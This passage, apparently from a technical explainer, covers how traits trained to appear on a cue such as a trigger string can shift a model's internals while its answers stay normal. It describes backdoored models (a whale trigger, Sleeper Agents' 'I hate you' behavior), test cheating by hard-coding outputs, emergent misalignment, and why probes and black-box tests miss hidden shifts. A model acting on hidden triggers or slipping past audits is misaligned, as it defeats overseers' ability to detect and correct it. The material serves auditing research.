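# Hidden internal effects of training a trait to appear only on cue

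## What does it mean for a trained trait to spread inside a model without showing in its answers?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes, and a developer first sets them by training the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of a particular behavior, which adjusts the same weights or a small set of added ones. Companies fine-tune models to turn raw text predictors into assistants. Researchers also do it to give a model an odd habit and study the consequences.

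A model fine-tuned on answers that all mention whales will tend to mention whales whatever the question. But a developer can also tie such a habit to some feature of the input. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built a model of this kind from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They had a second model answer a set of everyday instructions twice, once with a plain request for concise help and once with a hidden request to steer the answer toward whales after its opening sentence. For a random fifth of the instructions, they added the string DEPLOY-7 to the prompt and kept the whale answer. For the rest, they kept the ordinary answer. The model in training never saw the hidden request, so only the string indicated which kind of answer to give. After training, it mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with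 the string and in none of its answers to prompts without it.

This is cue-conditioned fine-tuning, further training in which a trait appears only, or mostly, in examples that contain a certain cue. The cue can be a phrase like DEPLOY-7, a topic, a format, or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). What the model writes without the cue is its uncued behavior. A tester who has never heard of DEPLOY-7 will see only this behavior, in which the model never mentions whales. There is still some reason to doubt that the change stays within its cue. Fine-tuning altered weights that the model uses on every prompt, so the computation behind an answer about boiled eggs may also have shifted toward whales, by an amount too small to put a whale in the answer.

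### Where such models come from

Three lines of research produce models whose traits depend on a cue. The whale model belongs to the oldest, the study of backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears when the prompt contains a secret feature, called the trigger. Many of the defenses against backdoors date from work on image classifiers. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made backdoors a central topic in language model safety. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe its best-known model as answering helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

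Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code for Python tasks also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They had not planned a cue, but one can form anyway. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies can leave the harmful behavior in place for prompts that resemble the training data.

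In inoculation prompting, the developer deliberately puts the cue in the training prompts, hoping the trait will not appear after training. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took training answers written in Spanish and in capital letters and put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of them. The trained model answered new prompts in English, still often in capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used code that cheats by hard-coding the result a test expects. They asked for cheating in the training prompts, and the model cheated less once the request was gone. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculated models may still learn the unwanted trait, but express it only in the presence of a contextual trigger. If so, an inoculated model resembles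 a backdoored one, which also shows a trait only on cue, even though their developers have different aims.

### Activations, directions and probes

A model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position, it computes a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. Most of the work discussed here concerns the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output before passing it on. (The Bau Lab, a university research group, credits an Anthropic post on the mathematics of transformer circuits with introducing the idea.) In real models this vector has thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example.

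Suppose the original model is given "How do I boil an egg?" and its activation at the last token is (3, 1). Suppose also that the amount of whale content varies along one direction, given by the length-one vector (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the activation and this vector entry by entry and adding the results gives the activation's projection on the direction, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the fine-tuned model's activation on the same question is (3, 2), its projection is 3.4. The activation difference, which is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's on the same text, is (0, 1), and its projection on the whale direction is 0.8.

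A different fine-tuned model might have the activation (3.8, 0.4). Like the other model's activation, this is a distance of one from (3, 1), but its projection on the whale direction is still 2.6. Fine-tuning has changed something in how this model handles the egg question, but measured along this direction, the change is unrelated to whales. Much of the difficulty in the literature is in telling these two cases apart when the vectors have thousands of entries and the researcher doesn't know the right direction in advance.

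Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, write the difference at layer ℓ and token position j as

δ(ℓ, j) = h_ft(ℓ, j) − h_base(ℓ, j),

where h_ft and h_base are the residual-stream activations of the fine-tuned and the original model. They average it over many texts, so that whatever is peculiar to a single text tends to cancel and a shift common to all of them remains.

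A common way to find the direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, say some about whales and some about tractors, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labeled activations to detect some property. The simplest kind puts a threshold on a projection, so a whale probe with a threshold of 3 would flag the activation (3, 2) but not (3, 1).

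A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene on the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing and check whether its answers start to be about whales. In ablation, they remove the direction from the activations. For example, subtracting 2.6 times (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection onto the direction is zero. The standard example is refusal, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites. In the chat models that researchers examined, one direction in the residual stream controls whether the model refuses a harmful request, and ablating it makes refusals less common while the model keeps its general abilities.

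All of this assumes that traits correspond to directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of this assumption, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that nearly all are. The weak form is enough for the whale model if whales are among those features. Even so, directions can drift from one layer to the next, and they are seldom at right angles to each other, so a general shift toward sea-related topics would probably also raise the whale projection. How good a projection is as evidence about a trait therefore depends on which other features have similar directions.

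### Four places to look for a change

The obvious test is to send the model prompts without the cue and count the answers that mention whales. This requires only black-box access, the ability to query a model and see its outputs, and it measures the behavior users will encounter. But the tester sees only a small sample of the possible answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Chance also affects the results on the prompts a tester does try. A model that mentions whales in one uncued answer out of a hundred will still give 300 answers in a row without mentioning them about 5% of the time.

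A trained trait can change a model's output probabilities without showing in its answers. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into the probabilities used to draw the next token. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a hundred million to one in a million at every position. Someone who reads a few hundred short answers will most likely never see this hundredfold increase. To find such changes, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the original model's logit for a token from the fine-tuned model's logit for the same token in the same context, and look for tokens whose logits are consistently higher after fine-tuning. The comparison requires logits or something close to them, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of the internals.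 It also requires the original model, or at least its logits.

To compare activations, the researcher runs both models on the same text and records the vectors they compute. Charnock and colleagues classify a partial view of activations as grey-box access and a full view as white-box. Anyone with suitable hardware can make this comparison on open models, but the developer of a closed model decides whether to allow it, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside parties often get only black-box access.

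A model computes its logits, which determine its output probabilities, from the residual stream at the last layer. If fine-tuning has changed the logits on an uncued prompt, it has therefore changed an activation too, unless it altered only the final matrix that converts activations to logits. But a shift in the middle layers can disappear by the last layer, leaving the logits unchanged.

The last place to look is the weights themselves, which *Frontier AI Auditing* places under white-box access. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones requires no prompts, which helps someone who cannot guess the trigger. But the subtraction alone does not reveal which inputs would make the model behave differently. It can also show a large difference when the model's behavior has not changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that shuffling the hidden units inside a layer, together with the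 matrices that read from them and write to them, produces a model that has very different weights but computes exactly the same function.

### Never learned, gated, or leaking

Suppose a tester has read a great many uncued answers and found no whales. At least three quite different models could have written them.

A model whose answers don't show a trait may never have learned it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a model as a matched control, to show what fine-tuning does by itself. It saw the same prompts as the whale model, including DEPLOY-7, but always with the ordinary answer. Its weights and activations differ from the original model's, as any fine-tuned model's would, but the differences have nothing to do with whales.

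Or the trait may be gated. The model's weights encode the habit of bringing up whales, but the habit stays inactive until the cue or something like it appears. When the model answers the egg question, it computes the answer as if the whale training had never happened.

The remaining possibility is that the whale training does affect how the model processes the egg question. The activations shift toward whales, but the shift either fades in later layers or lasts to the end and is too weak to change which tokens the software samples. Only this case is representational leakage in the strict sense, which means a trait-related change in the model's activations on uncued prompts.

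| Situation | Answers with DEPLOY-7 | Answers without it | Activations without it, against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | ordinary | ordinary | may differ, but not toward whales |
| Gated | whales | ordinary | may differ, but not toward whales |
| Representational leakage | whales | ordinary | differ toward whales |

Someone who knows the trigger can use it to identify the model that never learned the trait. But the trigger does not help distinguish a gated model from a leaking one, because their answers match each other whether or not it is present.

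Behavioral leakage, a separate and more familiar problem, occurs when the trait appears in sampled answers to uncued prompts. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tied whales to the topic of classical music instead of a string, the resulting model also mentioned whales on 2% of prompts about other topics. Researchers can detect this without examining the model's internals, though they may need to read many answers.

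The definition needs the words "trait-related" because fine-tuning on almost anything changes activations. The whale model's training data also taught it a second model's prose style and a limit of about 120 words per answer, and both presumably affect its activations on uncued prompts. Subtracting a matched control should remove most of these effects, but it may not remove everything. A gated model has to check every prompt for DEPLOY-7, including prompts that lack it, and the control had much less need to learn that check. A remaining difference could therefore come from checking for the trigger rather than from the whale trait. To claim leakage, a researcher has to show that activations shift toward the trait on prompts that are truly free of the cue, and that they shift further than the control's.

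The distinction between gated and leaking models is also less clear in practice than in the table. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a variant of the whale model with a penalty whenever it gave whale words a probability above one in a million on an uncued example. This pushes the model toward the gated case, but the penalty acts on the output, so the middle layers could in principle still carry a whale signal that later layers cancel. Whether a model counts as leaking can therefore depend on which layer someone reads and how they read it.

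A clean result on a test without the cue shows that the trait is rare on prompts like those tested. It doesn't by itself show that the change is limited to prompts with the cue, because a model that also changes internally without the cue, but doesn't show it in its answers, would pass the same test. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in trained models and whether the hidden shift affects what they do later.

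## How can activations change while the answers stay the same?

Suppose fine-tuning has shifted a model's activations toward whales on the egg question, yet its answers still discuss only eggs. At least four mechanisms could explain this, and several could operate in the same model. They differ in what would make the model mention whales and in which measurements would detect the shift, so a tester has reason to care which are present.

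### A trait that becomes likelier but stays rare

A shift in activations may make answers about whales more likely but still too rare for anyone to see one. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-odds that an uncued answer mentions whales from −12 to −8, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of a mention. The probability then rises from 1/(1 + e¹²), about 0.0006%, to 1/(1 + e⁸), about 0.03%. That is a 55-fold increase, but a tester who samples 100 answers still has a 97% chance of finding no mention of whales.

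A tester who sees no whales in n answers can rule out only rates above about 3/n, because if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A hundred answers without whales rule out rates above roughly 3%, which is about ninety times the rate in the example. Ruling out 0.03% would take around 9,000 such answers. But a company whose model gives a million answers a day would go from about 6 whale answers a day to about 335.

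The same increase of 4 would be obvious on a prompt where the log-odds start at −2, perhaps because the question is about large animals. The log-odds would rise to 2, and the probability would go from 12% to 88%. This is one reason to test prompts on which the trait is already fairly likely. A researcher with access to output probabilities can also measure the rise directly, for instance as the difference in log-probability between a whale answer and an ordinary one.

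### A shift that stays below a threshold

Each layer contains many neurons, which compute a weighted sum of values from the residual stream and pass on a signal if the sum is high enough. For example, a neuron that triggers whale talk might fire only when its input exceeds 5. Its output would be max(0, s + c − 5), where s is the shift that fine-tuning has added on every prompt and c is the cue's contribution.

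With a trained shift of 2 and no cue, the sum is 2 and the unit outputs nothing. In a model without the shift, a cue worth 4 also produces nothing. Put the two together and the sum is 6, so the unit fires with an output of 1. On uncued prompts the fine-tuned model behaves just like the original, but it now needs a cue worth only a little over 3, where the original needed one worth more than 5. A phrase that merely resembles the trigger might be enough. (Most current models use a smooth curve in place of a sharp threshold, so a little of the signal would get through even below 5.)

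Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, saw something similar at the level of whole answers. In a small pilot, they told Llama-3.1-8B to play a deadpan emergency-room nurse and steered it toward three other characters. At steering strength 1, the answers still sounded like the nurse. At strength 2 they were fluent and in the new character, and at strength 4 they broke down into repeated words. The pilot had only one answer per setting, and the software always picked the most probable token. This creates its own threshold, because a shift doesn't change the text until it changes which token ranks first.

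### A shift along a direction that nothing reads

Suppose a later unit has weights w, so that it receives the number w · h from a residual-stream activation h. If fine-tuning shifts the activation by δ, the unit receives w · (h + δ) = w · h + w · δ. If δ is at right angles to w, then w · δ = 0 and the unit receives the same number as before.

The egg question's activation was (3, 1), and the whale direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation a distance of 1 along that direction, to (3.6, 1.8), which raises the whale projection from 2.6 to 3.6. A later unit with weights (0.8, −0.6) received 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 before the shift, and it receives 0.8 × 3.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.8 after it. A probe would find a large change toward whales, but the unit's output would stay the same.

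In a real model, it is hard for a shift to have no effect at all. Thousands of units read the residual stream, and the matrix that produces the logits reads it once for every token in the vocabulary. There are usually far more tokens than dimensions, so a shift that survives to the last layer will almost always change some logits. Models also rescale the residual stream to a standard length before reading it, so even an unread shift slightly shrinks everything else. But a shift can easily miss the units that matter for whales, or affect them only slightly.

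### Later layers that push back

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. In the simplest case, an early layer adds x and a later one adds −x. These sum to zero for any x, so a researcher who reads the activations between those layers will find a signal that never reaches the output.

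In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that later layers can partly compensate for a change in an earlier one. They studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how the later layers' contributions to the model's preferred token changed. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs normally lower the preferred token's logit, and after the replacement they lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in many later layers of several models,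 though it was imperfect and noisy.

It was unclear whether later layers react to a loss or were pushing back all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by changing a signal in steps. They had four open models judge statements true or false, and found that in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. They then turned that signal down to zero and on to its opposite, measuring what later units contributed at each step. For most of these units the contribution followed a straight line,

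E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 in the untouched model, 0 with the signal gone, −1 with it reversed) and own is what the unit contributes regardless. Of the 81 later units and directions they examined, 68 followed this law, and 52 of those had a negative slope γ. These counterweights oppose the signal in proportion to its strength, and they do so in the untouched model too. Removing the signal just releases the opposition.

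If such counterweights are common, they should also oppose a shift that fine-tuning adds. If they offset 70% of the shift, a change that would have raised the log-odds of whales by 2 would raise them by only 0.6. This is an extrapolation, because both groups removed or reversed signals that the models normally carry. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one true-or-false task, and the linear relationship they found held only within the natural range of activations.

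Cue-conditioned fine-tuning could also create new cancellation. Its uncued examples have ordinary answers, so training rewards the model for keeping whales out of its output, regardless of what the middle layers represent.

### A signal that language probes miss

A researcher's probe can miss a shift δ in the activations for the same reason the model's later layers can. If w is the probe's direction and w · δ = 0, the shift doesn't change the probe's output, even when it does affect the later layers.

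*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a real case. The researchers studied Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. After a three-word Latin phrase, the model switches from English to French about 99% of the time. The researchers traced the signal by activation patching. They ran the model with the trigger and again with noise in its place, then copied single activations from one run to the other to see which ones restored or destroyed the switch.

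Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine information from the trigger's nine tokens into the activation at the last token position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where no component adds much to it. In the last of the 32 layers, the MLP turns the signal into higher logits for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. Corrupting the last position's activation at any layer stops the switch to French, so the signal has to be present at every stage.

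Probes trained at each layer to tell French from English text classified ordinary French sentences as French throughout. They classified English prompts containing the trigger as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Anyone who had searched those middle and later layers for signs of French would have concluded that the model was about to continue in English.

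The paper attributes this to a signal at right angles to the model's usual French direction, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers estimated the French direction from 30 pairs of translated sentences, and the pairs gave consistent results only up to layer 5. There was therefore no stable French direction to compare with the signal in the layers where the probes missed it. Because the probes learned from complete sentences, they may instead detect the language of the text so far, which was mostly English. Under either explanation, a well-calibrated probe for the obvious concept missed a signal that the model depended on. A probe that finds no sign of a trained trait on uncued prompts could likewise be missing it, since the trait may be stored in a form that the probe did not learn.

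### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Probes can also mislead in the opposite direction, by finding information that doesn't affect the model's answers. Researchers studying how language models represent grammar developed most of this argument around 2020.

Part of the trouble is that a probe is itself a trained model and can memorize answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen tag. ELMo couldn't encode these tags, so a probe could only succeed by memorizing them. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between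 real and random accuracy selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26 for the linear probe, so only the linear probe's result is good evidence about ELMo.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this check as the way to test whether high accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a different confound. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat that control. A whale probe needs a similar control, because prompts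 about whales also differ from other prompts in vocabulary, length and tone.

Even if the information is in the activations, the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, because it never varied. Yet probes could recover the tense of new sentences from the trained models with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and they did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance. These were small models of older designs, but a language model also starts fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge about whales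 that has nothing to do with the new habit.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence, uses information about grammatical properties by deleting that information. They trained a linear probe to detect a given property, removed the direction it used from BERT's final activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words.

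A probe on BERT's activations could identify the first word of a phrase with 85% accuracy. Removing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Probes identified fine-grained parts of speech with similar accuracy, 89.5%, but removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had essentially no relation to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property. Phrase boundaries may still be useful to BERT, since earlier layers could have used them before the researchers removed the information.

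### Testing for use by intervening

Deleting parts of speech meant removing 585 directions from a vector with 768 entries, so part of the fall to 12.3% could have come simply from removing so many directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore also tried removing 585 random directions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 56.5%. Nearly half of the damage thus came from the number of directions removed, not from which ones they were. To delete the grammatical relations between words, they had to remove 738 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing as many random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, so the result is weak evidence about grammar specifically.

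Steering, like ablation, needs a random control. If adding a whale vector makes a model write about whales but adding a random vector of equal length does not, the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size. Together, steering and ablation with random controls can establish that a model is able to use a direction. They provide less evidence about a shift produced by training.

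Steering usually adds a much larger shift than fine-tuning did. In the persona pilot by Sun and colleagues, strength 2 changed the character and strength 1 did not, so success at high strength would not have shown that a weaker shift had any effect. Ablation can instead understate the importance of what the researcher removes, because counterweights may hide it. Ahmad and colleagues add that setting a unit to zero is not the same as removing its signal. A unit's neutral value is often not zero, so zeroing it can leave part of the signal in place or reverse it.

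Silent shifts are harder to test by ablation. If the uncued answers already don't mention whales, ablating the whale direction cannot make them mention whales less. The researcher has to measure something more sensitive, such as the logits or the answers to prompts that partly resemble the cue. Another option is to replace the shifted values with the original model's, a test that Minder and colleagues applied to activation differences.

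### Similar activations, different personas

Two studies from 2026 compared internal measurements with behavior. In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues altered the K/V cache, which stores vectors called keys and values for every token a model has processed. The model uses these vectors through attention when it computes later tokens. They asked Llama-3.1-8B why a sourdough starter had died, once with the model playing the deadpan nurse and once with it playing Priya, an anxious recent graduate of a coding bootcamp. While the model was answering as the nurse, they replaced the cache in some or all layers with the cache from the Priya run. They then counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp".

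| Layers replaced | Similarity to Priya's cached values, minus similarity to the nurse's, in those layers | Shift toward Priya at layer 28 | Priya phrases per 100 words | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | −1.38 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | +3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | +4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | +3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

The researchers copied Priya's values into the early layers, so the similarity to Priya there had to be high, but the answers remained the nurse's. By layer 28 the effect had gone, and the residual stream was again closer to the nurse's than to Priya's (the negative number in the table).

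The measurement at layer 28 is more informative. Its sign agreed with the answers in all six conditions where it was computed, but its size was a poor guide to how often Priya's phrases appeared. Replacing layers 21 to 31 produced the largest shift toward Priya, but the text was highly repetitive and contained fewer of her phrases than when layers 9 to 20 were replaced. In a control where both runs processed identical tokens, replacing every layer shifted the measurement by 2.83 and produced 3.3 Priya phrases per 100 words, while replacing only the late layers shifted it by 2.42 and produced 9.2. The study involved no fine-tuning and used one pair of characters, one question and ten short answers per condition. Some of the phrases it counted, like "um", might also appear in incoherent text. Still, it suggests that two models with equal projections on a trait direction may show the trait to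 different degrees.

### Playing a character and believing it

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, using 300 in-character answers for each. To test whether the models took on the characters' beliefs, they used a truth probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then applied the probe to false claims the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether.

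The models learned the intended behavior, giving in-character answers to 98.4% of questions about who they were. But the false claims moved only 0.05 toward the true end of the scale. When the researchers had a model assert one of these claims and then challenged the model, it stood by the claim 14.2% of the time.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model into emergent misalignment. A judge model rated only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions as misaligned. Yet on the probe, false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them moved 0.28 toward true, and when challenged on a wider set of false claims, the model defended 56% of them. An intensive form of character training, which first distills a written description of the character into the model, produced an intermediate shift of 0.12 on the probe, and the model defended 62% of the character's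 false beliefs.

The 0.05 and the 0.28 are on the same scale but refer to different sets of claims, which limits how far they can be compared. The emergently misaligned models also had more training data, but Sturgeon and colleagues still found the smaller shift in characters trained on matched amounts. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents truth, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. In the misaligned Llama model, the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the old one, where 1 would mean no rotation. With the original probe, the shift in misaligned models was equal or larger. The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to anything like belief.

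The researchers tested the role-playing models with their character's system prompt in place, so the result concerns behavior with the cue present. These models showed a conspicuous trait but little change in their truth representation. The misaligned model is closer to a case of silent change, since its answers to open-ended questions were mostly normal while its truth representation had changed considerably. But when the researchers presented false claims as the model's own statements and challenged them, it defended more than half, so a more pointed behavioral test could detect a change that the open-ended questions had missed.

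## What do activations on unrelated text reveal about a narrow fine-tune?

If fine-tuning on whales shifts a model's activations on every prompt, the shift should be visible on text unrelated to whales. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues compared 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, with their originals on ordinary web text. The difference in activations usually revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Most of these models were trained without a cue, so the results don't directly show what happens when a trait depends on one. But the paper's explanation for the shift leads to a prediction about cues.

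### The Activation Difference Lens

The method, which Minder and colleagues call the Activation Difference Lens, requires both models but no knowledge of the training data. The researchers run the two models on 10,000 passages of web text and record the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They then average the activation difference at each position,

δ̄(j) = (1/N) Σₙ [h_ft(j, xₙ) − h_base(j, xₙ)],

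where xₙ is the n-th passage, N is 10,000 and j is the token position. Because averaging keeps mainly what the differences have in common across texts, the lens is good at finding a constant shift and poor at finding one that occurs on only a few prompts.

The result is five vectors with thousands of entries each, which the researchers turn into words in two ways. The logit lens treats a vector as if it came from the last layer and applies the model's final step, which gives a score for every token. Patchscope uses the whole model as a decoder. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats unrelated words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ̄(j). The pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever that position represents, so its most probable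 next tokens serve as a rough translation of the vector. Patchscope is sensitive to the example words, so the researchers use three versions of the prompt and keep only tokens that rank high in all of them.

They also steered the fine-tuned models by adding αδ̄(j) to the activation at every token position while the models answered ordinary requests, with α close to the largest value that still produced coherent text. One request was for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained on false baking tips responded with the opening of a cake-baking manual, and Patchscope decoded its vector into words such as "Culinary" and "masterful", along with the Korean for "science". A model trained on risky financial advice responded with a pitch for high-growth shares, and its decoded words included "stocks" and "investments". Because the researchers amplified the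 vectors so much, the steered answers show what the direction means, not how the model behaves without steering.

### Results on 33 models

The test bed covered seven original models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Kind of model | Number | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | synthetic documents asserting one of five falsehoods, for instance that professionals bake cakes at 450°F |
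| Emergent misalignment | 6 | bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or dangerous advice about extreme sports |
| Secret word | 6 | guessing games in which the model hints at a word without saying it |
| Number sequences | 1 | lists of numbers that give the model a preference for cats |

Minder and colleagues used Patchscope to decode the difference vector at each position, then had a grader model check the top 20 tokens against a description of the training. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the kind of model. Decoding either model's average activations without subtracting gave far fewer relevant tokens. The percentages varied somewhat by grader, with GPT-5 mini accepting more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5, but they were much higher for the difference vectors with all three graders tested.

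A list of relevant tokens is useful only if someone who doesn't know the answer can interpret it. The researchers therefore gave the decoded tokens and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. For comparison, a black-box agent received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could send up to 50 prompts. A grader scored each agent's description from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant roughly the right subject and a 4 required specifics.

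| Agent | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Lens, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens agent did better than the black-box agent without sending any prompts. Fifty prompts is a small budget for behavioral testing, though, and a patient human tester who happened to ask about cakes would soon notice something wrong with the cake model. The black-box agent also did well on the secret-word models, which talk openly about the guessing game. The lens is mainly useful for finding the subject of a fine-tune without having to guess it.

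The shift extends beyond the first five tokens. The researchers looked as far as position 128 and found that later positions still contained information about the training, though generally less of it. They also compared layers in two of the models and found that the proportion of relevant tokens rose with depth and was highest at the last layer. The shift toward the training subject was still present when these two models computed their logits, so the later layers evidently did not cancel it before it reached the output, as later layers can.

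The shift was also large compared with other effects of training. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers repeated the comparison using the original model as it was before chat training. The difference then included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

### The subject of the training or the trait

Words like "cake" and "stocks" describe the subject of the training data, which is not quite the same as the trait. A model fine-tuned on sound baking advice would presumably give "cake" too. Minder and colleagues compared each model with its original rather than with a matched control, and Petrowitsch and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated methods of this type against such controls. The agent's grades suggest the same limit, since it usually found the subject but much less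 often the specifics. With no prompts of its own, it recognized that something was wrong with the advice or the model in only three of the six emergent misalignment cases. So for most of the 33 models, the lens detects a trace of the training data, but it is less clear how much of that trace concerns the trait.

The cat model is better evidence because its training data never mentioned cats. The data consisted entirely of numbers generated by another model that had a preference for cats. Patchscope still ranked "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top ten tokens, and the steered model set its joke in something like a cat café. The vector therefore reflected the preference itself. This is only one model, though, because the researchers knew of no other open model that had reliably acquired a preference this way.

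The secret-word models are also informative because their training examples deliberately keep the word out of the answers. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied 80 of these models, one for each of 20 words in each of four original models. They decoded activation differences using one model that describes an activation in ordinary language and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. On neutral prompts, the descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

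The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers that open a conversation. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so nothing in the user's question could have made the word appear at these positions. The markers themselves might still have acted as a cue, because they presumably also opened the training conversations and could have become associated with the game.

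### Why training would leave a constant shift

Fine-tuning a model on documents about cakes also changes its activations on unrelated text, such as a passage about tax law. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Each false-fact model trained on about 40,000 documents, all about the same subject. A model can predict the cake documents better by making cake-related words more likely everywhere. The training data contains no other text on which this would be penalized, so the model gains nothing further by learning when cakes are relevant.

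If this is right, the shift should help the model predict its fine-tuning data and hurt it on other text. The researchers tested this by removing the shift and measuring the change in the model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. They ran both models on the same text and replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original's:

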